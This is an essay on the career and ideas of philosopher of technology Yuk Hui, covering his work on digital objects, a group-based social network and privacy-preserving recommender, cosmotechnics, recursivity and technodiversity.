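# Yuk Hui's career: from computer engineering to the philosophy of technology

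## Engineering in Hong Kong and a London thesis on digital objects

Yuk Hui is a philosopher of technology from Hong Kong. Erasmus University Rotterdam's profile page, *prof.dr. Y (Yuk) Hui*, lists him as Professor of Philosophy, holder of the Chair of Human Conditions and director of the Erasmus Institute for Philosophy and Technology. He writes on technology in European and Chinese thought, on cybernetics (the study of control and communication through feedback) and on artificial intelligence. His latest book, *Kant Machine* (2026), is about the limits of AI, according to the university's notice *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* (2026). Hui trained first as a computer engineer and came to philosophy through an objection to the kind of AI he was studying, which he took up again in his doctoral thesis.

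### Degrees and dates

Hui studied computer engineering at the University of Hong Kong from 2000 to 2003 and earned a Bachelor of Engineering. He then took a master's degree in cultural theory (2006–2007) and a doctorate (2007–2011) at Goldsmiths, University of London. These years come from a CV that a blog reposted under the title *Yuk Hui* (2019). City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. Yuk HUI* lists the same three degrees without dates, and the Goldsmiths repository dates the thesis to 2011. The media theorist Geert Lovink (2016) wrote in *Digital Objects and Metadata Schemes* that Hui had been roaming Europe since 2006, which fits the start of the master's course. Only the CV gives dates for the engineering degree. No public source describes his work between 2003 and 2006, and the CV's list of jobs starts in December 2009.

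Short biographies usually say that Hui studied philosophy at Goldsmiths. Hui's CV also gives philosophy as the subject of the doctorate, but the college files the thesis under its Centre for Cultural Studies, which existed from 1998 to 2017.

### Dreyfus's objection to AI

Hui told Lovink that his engineering degree focused on AI. During the degree he came across Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who attacked the AI research of the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers at that time mostly wrote programs that stored facts about the world as symbols and applied logical rules to them. In an interview for Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Yuk Hui* (2024), Hui summarized Dreyfus's argument that the researchers could only produce a "Cartesian AI" because they had adopted René Descartes's picture of the mind, in which a subject stands apart from a world of objects and describes them. Dreyfus expected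 this work to reach an impasse. Such a program might store the facts that a cup is a container, has a handle and stands on the table, but a person reading the newspaper reaches for their coffee without consulting a list of facts.

Dreyfus took his alternative from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976). In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger distinguishes two ways in which people encounter things. A thing is "present-at-hand" when someone stands back and considers it as an object with properties, and "ready-to-hand" when someone is simply using it. In his example of a hammer, a carpenter putting up a shelf picks up the hammer and thinks about the nail, without first forming an idea of the hammer and applying it. If the head works loose, the carpenter stops, turns the hammer over and sees an object with a wooden shaft, a certain weight and a fault. For Heidegger, the use comes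 first, and it makes sense only together with the nails, the boards, the wall and the person who wants a shelf.

"Heideggerian AI" was the name for research that tried to learn from this. Its supporters held that people find meaning in the world they act in, often without inner representations. Hui told Erasmus University Rotterdam that the name sounds "somewhat awkward" and that Heidegger would have rejected it at once. But he enjoyed the debate and gave it as one reason he went on to study philosophy, particularly phenomenology (the study of experience as people live through it). He also told interviewer Jordan Skinner that he had been reading Heidegger since his undergraduate work on AI.

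Dreyfus criticized programs built on hand-written symbols and rules, so his objection does not apply unchanged to present systems, which learn from data. Hui's thesis relies less on the prediction of an impasse than on the account of things behind it, in which what a thing is depends on its connections with other things and with the people who use it.

### Stiegler and Simondon

Hui took the rest of his conceptual tools from two French philosophers. Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020), who became his supervisor, argued that philosophers since Plato had repressed the question of technology. Stiegler held that people remember partly by means of external things, such as writing, recordings and databases, and he called this artificial memory "tertiary retention". He called it tertiary because Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, had already described two other forms: the lingering of one note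 of a melody as the next one sounds, and a listener's recall of the melody the following day.

Gilbert Simondon (1924–1989) published *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* in 1958. He studied how machines develop as their parts come to work together and as they make use of their surroundings. One of his examples is the Guimbal turbine, in which oil lubricates the machine and keeps water out, while the river both drives and cools it. Simondon called surroundings like the river, which the machine needs in order to run but which are not part of it, an "associated milieu".

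### The thesis

Hui wrote the thesis with funding from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. According to his CV, his supervisors were Stiegler, Matthew Fuller and the sociologist Scott Lash, and his examiners were Howard Caygill and Luciana Parisi.

His subject was the images, videos and Facebook items that now occupy much of people's day. Hui (2011), in *On The Existence of Digital Objects*, asked what kind of thing these are, and argued that a metaphysics made for natural objects cannot explain them. He calls them digital objects, meaning data to which a metadata scheme gives form. Engineers call the more elaborate schemes "ontologies", which are formal lists of the kinds of thing a system recognises and the possible relations between them. Hui uses the word both in this sense and in its philosophical sense, the study of being.

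Objects were a fashionable topic at Goldsmiths when Hui began. The college had hosted a conference on "speculative realism" in 2007, and the American philosopher Graham Harman was using Heidegger's example of the hammer to argue that every object withdraws from its relations. Hui told Skinner that this fascinated him at first. He came to the opposite view, that a tool in use reveals a multitude of relations. He also objected that a general theory of objects, with examples such as chairs, tables and billiard balls, leaves out the history of technology.

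So he traced that history for the web, starting with GML, a markup language that IBM developed in the 1960s. A markup language labels parts of a text so that a program can tell a heading from a paragraph. In *What Is a Digital Object?*, an article in *Metaphilosophy*, Hui (2012) described the line from GML through its successor SGML to HTML, the language of ordinary web pages, and on to XML and the ontologies of the "semantic web". The semantic web was a plan by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, for data that machines could interpret and combine across sites.

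Hui does not treat this as steady progress, because he counts HTML as a loss. GML made programs within one machine compatible. HTML reached much further, but it was a lightweight language that connected objects with little more than hyperlinks. From a hyperlink, software can read only that one page points to another. With a web ontology, it can read that the first page describes a person, the second a book, and that the person wrote the book, and it can draw conclusions from this. Hui borrows Simondon's word and says that the objects become more "concrete", meaning that their concepts are better defined and their relations more explicit. They also become more like programs, since a class in an ontology can pass its properties on to the classes below it, as in object-oriented programming. Hui told Lovink that an engineer at a 2010 conference had remarked that the field now dealt with things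 rather than mere data.

### Relations in place of substance

Since Aristotle, many philosophers have explained a thing by its substance, which persists while its accidental properties change. An apple that turns from green to red is still the same apple. Hui asks what could play the role of substance in a digital object. Where the user sees a coloured picture, a programmer finds a text file, and beneath it are binary code, then voltages at logic gates, then silicon. None of these layers explains the object that the user drags, edits or deletes.

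This descent rules out matter as the substance. But Hui himself reports that Aristotle had already rejected matter and settled on form. Hui makes a different argument against form. Someone can rewrite the whole code of a digital object, change its identity or delete it in a second, so he asks what the substance was. This argument is less convincing, because an Aristotelian could answer that a file with entirely new code is a new object and that the old one has ceased to exist.

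Skinner raised a related objection with Hui, from followers of Thomas Aquinas who hold that a substance is always in relation to others, so nobody has to choose between substance and relations. Hui replied that anyone who believes a Facebook status update has a substance must show what it is. He suspected that it would turn out to be the entanglement of relations itself. This reply makes his own case depend on whether relations explain more than substance does.

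Hui distinguishes two kinds of relations. Discursive relations, which he develops from David Hume, are those that people can state and compare, such as one thing resembling another, lying next to it or causing it. Existential relations, which come from Heidegger, concern a thing's place in somebody's life and involve time, including what the person remembers, cares about and expects. Hui explained to Lovink that the pair also reworks a medieval distinction between relations "according to speech" and "according to being", which he renamed to get away from substance and theology. In his account, technology is largely the work of discovering discursive relations and giving them material form, such as the touching wheels of a clock or code on the web.

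Hui's own examples of digital objects include images on Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Suppose a woman uploads a picture of herself and her brother on a ferry pier. The metadata consist of the date and time, the coordinates, the camera model, her account name and the tags "pier" and "brother". Software can calculate with all of these, so it can find other pictures from the same pier, afternoon or camera, which are linked to hers by discursive relations.

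The brother emigrated a week later. For the woman this is the last picture of the two of them at home, and she tends to look at it before she telephones him. A stranger with full access to the metadata would learn none of this. The two kinds of relation also affect each other, and Hui calls this part of the model dynamic. If the site shows her the picture on the same day every year, a match between two dates determines when she thinks of her brother. If she then adds a tag with the name of his new city, she turns some of her attachment into data, and the picture appears in new searches.

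### The book and its critics

The thesis became Hui's first book, *On the Existence of Digital Objects*, which the University of Minnesota Press published in 2016 with a foreword by Stiegler. It has three parts, on objects, relations and logics.

Maria Dada explains Hui's terms in *Yuk Hui, 'On The Existence of Digital Objects'*, a review for the journal *Theory, Culture & Society*. Individuation is Simondon's word for the process by which something becomes a distinct individual. He applied it to matter, living beings and human groups, and kept a narrower word, "individualisation", for technical objects. Hui uses "individualisation" for the development of markup languages and data schemes, which engineers define. He claims that digital objects also undergo individuation, and he needs Heidegger's relations to make that claim.

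Dada considers the last chapter, on "tertiary protention", the high point. Protention is Husserl's term for anticipation, as when a listener expects the next note. Stiegler's tertiary retention covers artificial memory, and Hui adds artificial anticipation. A simple example is a recommendation algorithm that predicts which video a viewer will want next and proposes it before the viewer has formed a wish. Hui gave Lovink the example of debt, which records the past and also commits the debtor to a future action.

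Lovink admired the book but doubted its prospects. He asked why engineers had not foreseen the rise of monopolies such as Google and Facebook, and he called information science's approach to ontology naive, if not shortsighted. In his view, a philosopher who gives that approach deeper foundations may be serving an "insular engineering class". He wondered whether such "ontological adventures" could succeed without a political angle. He also worried that the most powerful algorithms are secret, so a philosopher can only speculate about them.

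Lovink made the objection in his introduction to their conversation, and Hui never answered it directly. He came closest when they discussed the semantic web. Lovink thought that the large companies had no interest in a formal reordering of protocols and had pushed the scientists aside. Hui thought the companies were interested, but that each wanted its own protocols and resisted common standards. He said that the semantic web's supporters had aimed at a world of automation, but "a world is more than automation; it also has politics", and that they had nothing to say about the industry. He mentioned his own attempt to do better, an alternative to Facebook that he had worked on with Stiegler and the web researcher Harry Halpin in 2012.

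This concedes most of Lovink's complaint about the engineers, but it does not settle whether a theory of relations leads to any political position. Hui had offered a reasonable but brief argument for a connection in the 2012 article, drawing on Stiegler. If people remember and anticipate through digital objects, then whoever controls those objects and the algorithms that sort them has some control over what people recall and expect, and a question about cognition becomes one about power.

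Dada thought the book did not carry through the political purpose Hui promises in the introduction. The only project she could find was the redesign of Facebook, which reminded her of failed networks such as Ello and Google+. She attributed this to his decision to set aside the physical side of digital objects. Simondon's account of alienation, which Hui says he is building on, requires machines, places and bodies. Hui writes that people now have to adapt to the rhythm of the technical system mentally as well as physically, but Dada complains that he does not develop the point.

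## Research in Paris and habilitation in Lüneburg

In his first postdoctoral post, Hui worked on the alternative to Facebook that he had mentioned to Lovink. His 2019 CV lists him as a researcher from January to September 2012 at the Institut de recherche et d'innovation (IRI), which Stiegler directed at the Centre Pompidou in Paris. In October 2012 he moved to Leuphana University in Lüneburg, a town near Hamburg, where he wrote his habilitation thesis.

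### A social network built around groups

According to IRI's *SocialWeb*, a project description from the planning stage, the Paris team asked what "social" means after Facebook and what collective intelligence is after crowdsourcing. The Office of Naval Research Global, which pays for research abroad for the US Navy, funded the project. Alexandre Monnin and Harry Halpin coordinated it, Hui did the research, and the engineer Julia Anaya worked on the software.

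In *Collective Individuation*, Hui and Halpin traced the design of Facebook back to Jacob Moreno, a psychologist who drew some of the first maps of social relationships in the 1930s. At a training school for girls in Hudson, New York, pupils were running away at more than 14 times the normal rate. Moreno surveyed the girls about their relationships, mapped their answers and used the map to propose a different way of grouping them, after which fewer ran away.

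In such a map, each person is a dot and each relationship is a line between two dots, so erasing the lines leaves the dots intact. Hui and Halpin objected that this makes individuals the basic, unchanging units and reduces a group to the sum of its members and their ties. They argued that families, clans and tribes existed before anyone thought of an autonomous individual. Facebook nevertheless uses the same model. Its basic record is one person's profile, and it mainly offers small individual actions such as liking a post. Groups form there only as a by-product. Hui and Halpin added that Facebook's business contradicts this model, since the company uses people's connections to recommend products and so helps produce the desires that supposedly belong to the individual.

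A sociologist could reply that dots and lines are only a method, and that drawing them doesn't require believing that individuals come first. This is a fair answer to the historical argument but a weaker defence of Facebook, because on a website the diagram determines what people can do.

Hui and Halpin took their remedy from Simondon's theory of individuation, in which a person and a group take shape together. They thought this happens when people share a project. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, for example, volunteers there and abroad used the Ushahidi platform to collect text messages and map where people needed help. Hui and Halpin therefore wanted a site where every user belonged to a project. Project members would set a goal, assign tasks and track progress, and projects could merge or split. A group could choose to be anonymous. Its members would share encryption keys so that even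 the people running the server could not read their data.

This design is hard to reconcile with IRI's objection that crowdsourcing turns online activity into production by a crowd that does not understand what it is doing. A site that assigns and monitors tasks also turns online activity into work, and Ushahidi's map of Haiti is a well-known example of crowdsourcing. The difference must be that the members choose and understand the goal. It is also unclear what the site would have offered people who only wanted to keep in touch with their relatives.

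*Another Social Network is Possible!*, a tribute to Stiegler that Halpin and Lovink drafted in 2021, describes what the team built. Halpin led the design with help from interns. He started from Crabgrass, the anarchist collective Riseup's open-source software, which let a small invited group share one timeline of updates, along with wikis, forums and files. Crabgrass required all groups to be on a single server, so the team used XMPP, an open standard for passing messages between servers, to let people in different groups on different servers share, edit and tag texts and media.

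The prototype never got beyond a proof of concept, because Stiegler lacked the continued funding to employ the programmers it needed. Halpin and Lovink claim that it led to some later work. Halpin later started social web standards at the World Wide Web Consortium, and parts of these now support the Fediverse, a loose federation of independent social networks. He and Stiegler also set up a European project that worked on Messaging Layer Security, a protocol for encrypting group conversations.

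Halpin is describing his own work here, and Hui had left Paris by then. The inheritance is also partial. Mastodon, the best-known service in the Fediverse, runs on many servers and so shares the prototype's decentralisation. But it still gives each person a profile and followers, so it lacks the prototype's main idea. The encryption protocol is closer to that idea because its basic unit is the group.

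### Recommendations from mixed ratings

Hui returned to groups in a project with engineers from Princeton and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. In *Privacy Preserving Recommendation System Based on Groups*, Shang, Hui and colleagues (2013) sought to avoid having to choose between anonymity and personalisation. A site normally collects each customer's ratings to recommend films. They proposed that it receive only a group's mixed ratings. They compared the group to the river in Simondon's example of the turbine, because the group would both protect its members and help the system run.

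Shang, Hui and colleagues (2014) presented the method in *Beyond Personalization and Anonymity* at a computing conference in South Korea. Each member's device turns their ratings into a table of comparisons, with a 1 wherever the member prefers one film to another. It then repeatedly picks another member at random and swaps a randomly chosen entry with theirs. When the swapping stops, everyone uploads a table that includes some of other members' preferences. The server combines these tables into a ranking for the group and builds a network of groups, films and genres. It scores the films by a random walk through the network, much as Google's PageRank scores web pages. Each device then removes the films its owner has already rated.

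To measure anonymity, they calculated the effective number of people from whom an entry could have come:

A = 2^H, where H = −Σ p_u log₂ p_u

Here p_u is the probability that the entry came from member u. If the server knows the source, A is 1. If all eight members of a group are equally likely sources, H is 3 and A is 8. Shang and colleagues proved that A approaches the group's size as swapping continues, but this may take a very long time. Their test used 1,682 films. At that size, their formula implies that each member would have to start about 1.4 million swaps, on average, before a given entry moved once. They also assumed that group members are trustworthy.

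The films and the ratings of 943 users came from MovieLens, a standard dataset. It contains no social groups, so the team grouped the users by gender, age or occupation. They compared their results with those of two existing personalised methods, L+ and ItemRank, and of a version of their own network that used individual ratings. The test used films that users had given the highest rating.

| Method | Average position in the list (lower is better) | Share of test films in the top 5 | In the top 10 | In the top 50 |
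|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups by occupation | 10.6% | 14.9% | 24.0% | 51.8% |
| ItemRank | 11.5% | 16.9% | 23.3% | 50.4% |
| L+ | 11.6% | 15.7% | 23.4% | 48.1% |
| Own network with individual ratings | 7.9% | 21.9% | 30.3% | 59.1% |

Shang and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the groups outperformed both existing methods. This was true on average position and from the top 10 onwards, but both existing methods did better in the top 5, the films a viewer sees first. The team also tried 21 random groups, which reached an average position of 11.0%, so about half of the occupation groups' lead over ItemRank remains when members are grouped at random. The experiment supports pooling data for privacy, but it doesn't test Simondon's theory of individuation, because librarians who have never met are not a collective in his sense.

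### Lüneburg, Weimar and the habilitation

Hui was a postdoctoral researcher at Leuphana's Centre for Digital Cultures until July 2015. He then became a lecturer in philosophy and a researcher at the university's institute for digital media. The Dutch Art Institute lists him as a research associate on "Technoecology of Participation", a project of the German Research Foundation.

During these years he also researched "Les Immatériaux", an exhibition that the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard curated with Thierry Chaput at the Centre Pompidou in 1985. Visitors wore headphones and walked through a maze of displays about new materials, computers and telecommunications. Lyotard wanted them to feel uncertain about a world in which people no longer simply mastered matter. Hui and Andreas Broeckmann edited a book on the exhibition, *30 Years after Les Immatériaux* (2015).

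The habilitation usually requires a second major thesis after the doctorate. Successful candidates receive the *venia legendi*, the right to teach a subject independently. Hui's subject was philosophy, and his supervisor was the philosopher Roberto Nigro. Hui's CV lists the habilitation as "submitted, expected 2018", a forecast that was still there when the blog reposted the CV in September 2019. Erasmus University Rotterdam states that he obtained the habilitation in 2020. Most probably, he submitted the thesis by 2018 and qualified in 2020.

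His book *Recursivity and Contingency* came out in early 2019, so it may have grown out of the thesis. This is a guess, because his biographies do not give the thesis's title.

Hui later taught at Bauhaus University Weimar. A biography by the CCCB, a cultural centre in Barcelona, places him there around the beginning of 2021 but gives no job title. Re-Imagine Europe, a European arts project, dates his teaching at Leuphana to 2012–2018, although his CV still listed him as a lecturer there in 2019.

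### Cosmotechnics

*The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016) responds to a 1953 lecture in which Heidegger described technology as a way in which things appear to people. For the Greeks, *techne* (craft) was a way of bringing something forth, related to *physis* (nature that grows by itself). Modern technology, he argued, makes everything appear as stock for people to order and use. A power plant on the Rhine, for example, makes the river appear as a supply of water pressure.

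Hui argues that the history of how *techne* became modern technology is European. As Skinner noted in their interview, Hui finds no equivalents of *techne* and *physis* in Chinese thought. If he is right, China does not share this history, even though it now has the same power plants.

In the book, Hui sets out a contradiction modelled on Kant's antinomies, pairs of opposed claims that both seem to have good arguments. The first claim, which is close to what Stiegler taught, is that technology is universal, because people everywhere extend their bodies and memories with tools. The opposite claim is that a culture's view of the cosmos makes some kinds of technical activity possible and limits others. Hui wants to keep both, and he uses the term "cosmotechnics" for what the first leaves out, the way technical activity joins a culture's view of the cosmos to its moral order.

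His Chinese case relies on two words, *qi* and *dao*. *Qi* means a tool or vessel and is a different word from the *qi* that means breath or energy. *Dao* means the way. An ancient commentary on the *Book of Changes* places *dao* above form and *qi* below it. Hui reads Chinese thought as a long effort to keep the two together.

One of Hui's examples is the butcher Ding in the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic. Ordinary butchers hack at bones and need a new knife every month. Ding's knife is still sharp after nineteen years because he guides it through the gaps in the joints. He tells his ruler that he cares about the *dao*, which goes beyond skill, and the ruler replies that he has learned from Ding how to nourish life. The tool, the structure of the ox and a lesson about living all belong to one activity. Ritual vessels have a similar role in Confucian thought, because people use them in ceremonies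 that maintain the order between themselves, their ancestors and heaven.

Hui places the break after the Opium Wars of the nineteenth century. Chinese reformers wanted Western ships and guns, and adopted the motto "Chinese learning as substance, Western learning for use". They treated these machines as mere *qi* that could serve an unchanged *dao*. Hui thinks this separated *qi* from *dao*, because the machines came from a different way of understanding nature.

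Hui told Skinner that modernisation synchronises people, with machines aligning their rhythms and translation aligning their ideas. He therefore sees little point in debating which civilisation was ahead. One historian may argue that China had better paper, and another may reply that only whole technical systems can be compared, but both assume they are measuring the same thing.

A historian could object that Hui makes one tradition out of many. The Mohists, an ancient school that studied optics and the defence of cities, fit his account less well than Confucians and Daoists do. A philosopher's story about a butcher is also poor evidence of what butchers thought. Hui partly answered this objection when he told Skinner that people who know sinology would find his approach atypical, because he was constructing a line of technological thought from several episodes that other histories had obscured.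 Such a line is enough for the argument against Heidegger, which needs only one real case of a different relation to technology, but it does not establish that China as a whole had a cosmotechnics of its own.

Another worry, which Hui shares, is that a philosophy of this kind may encourage nationalism. He told Skinner that ancient thought, whether Greek or Chinese, is powerless if people merely repeat it under present technical conditions, and that this powerlessness is a source of fascist tendencies. He wants to draw on tradition without a "home coming". Instead of translation he proposes "transduction", Simondon's word for a transformation in which something acquires a new structure, and he expects to see this in a re-appropriation of modern technology. He gave Skinner no example of a device or system that people had re-appropriated in this way, so it is hard to tell what would count as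 success.

### Machines that resemble organisms

While writing about China, Hui was studying accidents in automated systems, a subject he had taken up in 2013. Rietveld Academie's *On Algorithmic Catastrophe* announces a talk by Hui on the "flash crashes" of financial markets and how to understand contingency in algorithms. He explained the problem to Skinner with two of Aristotle's words for chance. Whether a tossed coin lands on heads is a matter of *automaton*, which Hui connects with probability. If a man goes to the market and happens to meet his debtor, who happens to have the money, that is *tyche*, which is beyond calculation. Hui sees automation as a struggle of *automaton* against *tyche*.

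*Recursivity and Contingency* traces the history of this struggle. In *On Recursivity and Contingency*, Lovink (2019) asked Hui to define both terms. Hui began with programming, where a recursive function calls itself, as in f(x) = f(x − 1) + a. To find f(3), the program must compute f(2), which requires f(1), and so on until it reaches a value that the programmer has fixed. Hui has admired recursion since he was a student, because it can solve a complicated problem in a few lines of code. He then widened the term to cover feedback in general, and described it as a spiral that deviates from itself each time it returns.

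The programming example does not support the wider meaning, because the function gives the same result every time and nothing unexpected enters it. A spiral needs contingency, something unexpected from outside. An unexpected event may stop a machine with linear causality, such as a clock, but a recursive system can absorb the event and develop through it. Hui's examples of recursive systems are organisms and machine learning.

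He traces this idea to Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790). Kant distinguished judgments that apply a given rule from "reflective" ones, which start with a particular thing and have to find the rule. He thought we need reflective judgment to understand organisms, whose parts produce and maintain one another. Hui follows this organic way of thinking through Schelling and Hegel to twentieth-century biology and cybernetics. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in 1948 that modern automata exist in the same kind of time as living things. Wiener considered the quarrel between mechanists, who explain life as a machine, and vitalists, who deny that this is possible, a badly posed question.

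For Hui, Wiener's remark changes the task of philosophy. Philosophers since Kant had defined their thinking against the machine, and many people still regard organic thinking as a remedy for industrialism. If machines now work organically, that remedy is aimed at older machines. Hui wants philosophers to stop being content with the organic and to resist its tendency to absorb everything into one system. In his last chapter, he draws on Lyotard for a philosophy of fragmentation.

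The book's other line of thought is "organology", in which tools are organs that living beings create outside their bodies. Hui follows it from Henri Bergson and Georges Canguilhem to Simondon and Stiegler, and then alters it. Stiegler had treated tools as inorganic matter that humans organise, but Hui told Lovink that machines are becoming gigantic systems that organise human lives. He calls them the "organizing inorganic". This change in machines is the best reply to Evgeniy Ivakhnenko (2022), who asked in a review for *Epistemology & Philosophy of Science* what had happened in recent decades to make Hui reassemble Wiener's machines.

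Lovink doubted that the organic vocabulary helped. He said that most software is dead and predictable, and asked what anyone gains by regarding killer drones as organic. He also belonged to a political generation that had questioned biological metaphors for society, and pointed out that engineers consciously make these systems. Hui answered that "mechanical" refers to linear causality and not to machines as such, so a machine that works through feedback is no longer mechanical in his sense. He accepted that one could call the present an age of neo-mechanism.

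This clarifies the terms, but Hui had no direct answer to the point about engineers. Kant's comparison also weakens Hui's case. Kant wrote that a watch is not an organism because it cannot replace a missing part, repair itself or produce another watch. A smartphone cannot do these things either. It resembles an organism in its use of feedback, but it still depends on a company to build it, repair it and decide what it is for.

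## Teaching in Asia and building a research network

Hui was still working in Lüneburg when he began teaching in China. In 2015 he became visiting professor of philosophy and technology at the China Academy of Art in Hangzhou, according to the University of Tokyo's profile of him. Stiegler was a distinguished professor there from 2015 to 2019, and the two taught a master class together every spring, according to a biography reposted on a blog in 2019. During these years Hui arrived at the idea of technodiversity, the claim that there are, and should be, several kinds of technology and of technological thought.

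### Hong Kong and Tokyo

In 2019 Hui became visiting associate professor at the School of Creative Media of City University of Hong Kong, but at first he kept a post in Germany. He and Stiegler lectured on art in Taipei and Hsinchu that November, and the announcement from ICCS, a Taiwanese centre for cultural studies, listed him as a lecturer in the media faculty at Weimar (*藝術,在21世紀能做什麼?*, 2019). He moved to Hong Kong around the time of the Covid-19 pandemic and became professor of philosophy of technology and media in 2022. City University of Hong Kong's *HUI, Yuk* also lists a research award from the school that year.

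Some biographies put the school at the wrong university. The CCCB's, for example, places it at the University of Hong Kong, where Hui had studied engineering, instead of City University.

In November 2022 Hui won a Humanities and Social Sciences Prestigious Fellowship from Hong Kong's Research Grants Council. The Hong Kong Government's *List of Awardees* (2022) includes him among ten recipients. According to The Standard's *RGC funding support for research talents*, each fellowship provided up to HK$1 million (about US$128,000) for up to twelve months to cover relief teachers, travel and publication. In the preface to *Machine and Sovereignty*, Hui (2024) wrote that the fellowship freed him from teaching to finish the book and paid for its free online edition.

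He spent part of the fellowship in Japan, working on the same book as a "Tokyo College Professor" at the University of Tokyo from 1 April to 7 May 2023. Later biographies accurately call this five-week post a visiting professorship. He started in Rotterdam that September. It is unclear when his Hong Kong post ended. The author note in NewSouth Books' *Machine and Sovereignty* still lists him as a professor in both cities, but City University of Hong Kong now lists him as a former member of staff.

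### The Research Network for Philosophy and Technology

Hui started the Research Network for Philosophy and Technology in 2014, before any of these appointments. According to its *Annual Report* (2022), the network aims to study varieties of technological thought beyond the "Promethean" one, in which humans seize the power to master nature. It also looks for ways non-modern thought could be relevant to modern technology.

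A manager and several coordinators run the network in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, with the backing of an academic committee of established scholars. Partner institutions help with the events. In 2022 the committee included the American philosopher Carl Mitcham, the Japanese critic Hiroki Azuma, the president of the China Academy of Art, Gao Shiming, and Matthew Fuller, one of Hui's doctoral supervisors. All 18 people on the committee's list, which still included Stiegler, came from Europe, North America or East Asia, a narrow base for a project about the world's varieties of thought. The eight younger research affiliates came from a wider range of places, including India, Chile and Mexico.

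In the year to May 2022 the network held eight research seminars, a workshop on Hegel and technology, several book talks and the first annual lecture in memory of Stiegler, which Hui gave. In one book talk, the media scholar Wendy Chun discussed homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. She traced the idea to research on white residents' attitudes in segregated American public housing, and argued that recommendation systems built on it produce angry clusters of similar people. She had already spoken on the subject in 2016, at a conference in Hangzhou that Hui introduced, as the programme in Digital Milieu's *Forces of Reticulation* (2016) shows. Her argument also bears on Hui's own film recommender, which had sorted users by gender, age or occupation.

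A symposium on Chinese medicine in December 2021, held with the Guangdong Times Museum in Guangzhou, shows what the network means by non-modern thought. The organisers extended Hui's argument about synchronisation to knowledge, arguing that whatever did not fit a single line of progress had come to be seen as pre-modern. They rejected the usual compromise, in which tradition supplies the soul and modern science the body, because they considered this division a product of early modernity. They shared Hui's worry about nationalism, and suggested that traditional knowledge could lead to new ideas because it is incompatible with science. That may be true, but patients also need to know whether a treatment works, and the organisers' statement does not discuss how to find out.

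The network's journal, *Technophany*, first appeared in May 2021. Hui is its founding editor, and Radboud University Press in the Netherlands publishes it. The first themed issue, in Spanish and English, was about whether there could be a Latin American cosmotechnics. *Technophany*'s *Lyotard and the 21st Century* (2025), which Hui edited with the Dutch philosopher Pieter Lemmens, marks the centenary of Lyotard's birth. It came out in August 2026.

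In the Lyotard issue, Franziska Aigner argues against a belief Hui shares with Stiegler, that philosophers repressed the question of technology and can now recover it. She uses Sigmund Freud's distinction between secondary repression, in which a person pushes away something they once knew and may be able to remember, and primary repression, in which the thing never registered. Aigner argues that philosophy's relation to technology is of the primary kind, so philosophers cannot recover the question simply by remembering it. If she is right, rereading Plato for a buried theory of technology will not be enough to recover it either.

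Besides the journal, the Research Network for Philosophy and Technology publishes commentaries. In one from April 2025, listed in its newsletter, Halpin interviewed the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who said that a language model "has a representation of care, it doesn't care". Dreyfus had earlier made a similar complaint about symbolic programs. Hui also edited *Cybernetics for the 21st Century*. Its first volume, *Epistemological Reconstruction*, was published in Hong Kong in January 2024 and raises the question of why cybernetics matters now. A second symposium, "Cybernetics to Come", continued the project.

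Hui has been a juror of the Berggruen Prize for Philosophy and Culture since 2020, and Erasmus University Rotterdam lists him as jury chair in 2025. The Berggruen Institute, which awards the prize, also supported his research in 2021 and 2022. According to his website, Digital Milieu, he served on the programme committees of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in 2019 and 2021. These committees review submitted papers, so he kept some contact with the field he had trained in. He also translated Simondon's *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* into Chinese (2024), after earlier translations of Stiegler and the anthropologist David Graeber.

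### Technodiversity

Hui gave a keynote, "On Technodiversity", in Geneva in May 2018, and he says he developed the concept in *Recursivity and Contingency*. The concept generalises his argument about China. If China had its own cosmotechnics, other cultures may have had theirs, and the future need not follow a single path either. City University's summary of a magazine feature on Hui, *行星思維* ("Planetary Thinking", 2022), calls East Asia a testing ground for the idea.

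Publishers outside the English-speaking world were the first to take up the term "technodiversity". Collections of Hui's essays with the word in the title or subtitle appeared in Buenos Aires and São Paulo in 2020, and later in Oslo, Prague and Rome. In *Noodiversity, technodiversity*, written during the lockdown of March 2020, Stiegler (2022) paired the word with "noodiversity", the diversity of ways of thinking. In *Machine and Sovereignty*, Hui adds biodiversity and treats the three as connected.

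*Vertical Atlas*, a collection of maps, essays and artworks, contrasts technodiversity with the single "mono-technological" world that large technology companies promote. The term does not mean using one machine in different ways or having more gadgets to choose from. Suppose a hospital in Guangzhou buys software that classifies patients by disease, and its doctors add a list of herbal prescriptions under each disease. They use the software differently from doctors in Boston, but it still classifies patients in the same way. Practitioners of Chinese medicine often treat two people with the same disease differently, because they see different patterns of symptoms. Software built around those patterns would be closer to what Hui has in mind, because it would have a different ontology, in the engineer's sense, and would lead doctors to notice other things.

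A sceptic could reply that both programs run on the same chips, operating system and network, so the difference is shallow. Hui faces a hard question about how deep the differences must go, because shared standards often make a technology useful. The separate company protocols he had complained about to Lovink were diverse in a sense, but they all served the same business. Hui therefore needs a way to tell valuable diversity from mere incompatibility. One answer, based on cosmotechnics, is that the difference should come from another understanding of nature and of how to live, but an engineer couldn't work out from this which layers of a system to share.

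Another of the network's seminars showed that a different political aim is not enough to produce a better technology either. In the early 1970s the Chilean government of Salvador Allende hired the British cybernetician Stafford Beer to build Cybersyn, a system for coordinating the national economy. A related plan, Cyberfolk, was meant to let citizens signal their satisfaction to the government. The artist and writer Sohin Hwang studied the designs and found that they promised people agency while treating them as programmable material. She argued that Cyberfolk set the government and the people against each other, and proposed a corrected version.

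### *Art and Cosmotechnics*

*Recursivity and Contingency* became the first volume of a trilogy. Hui told Erasmus University Rotterdam that the three books follow the concept of the organic through epistemology (the theory of knowledge), aesthetics and political thought. The second, *Art and Cosmotechnics* (2021), also came out of his work in Asia. From 2019 he published instalments in Japanese in *Genron*, the journal that Azuma founded, including one on the logic of *shanshui* ("mountain and water") painting.

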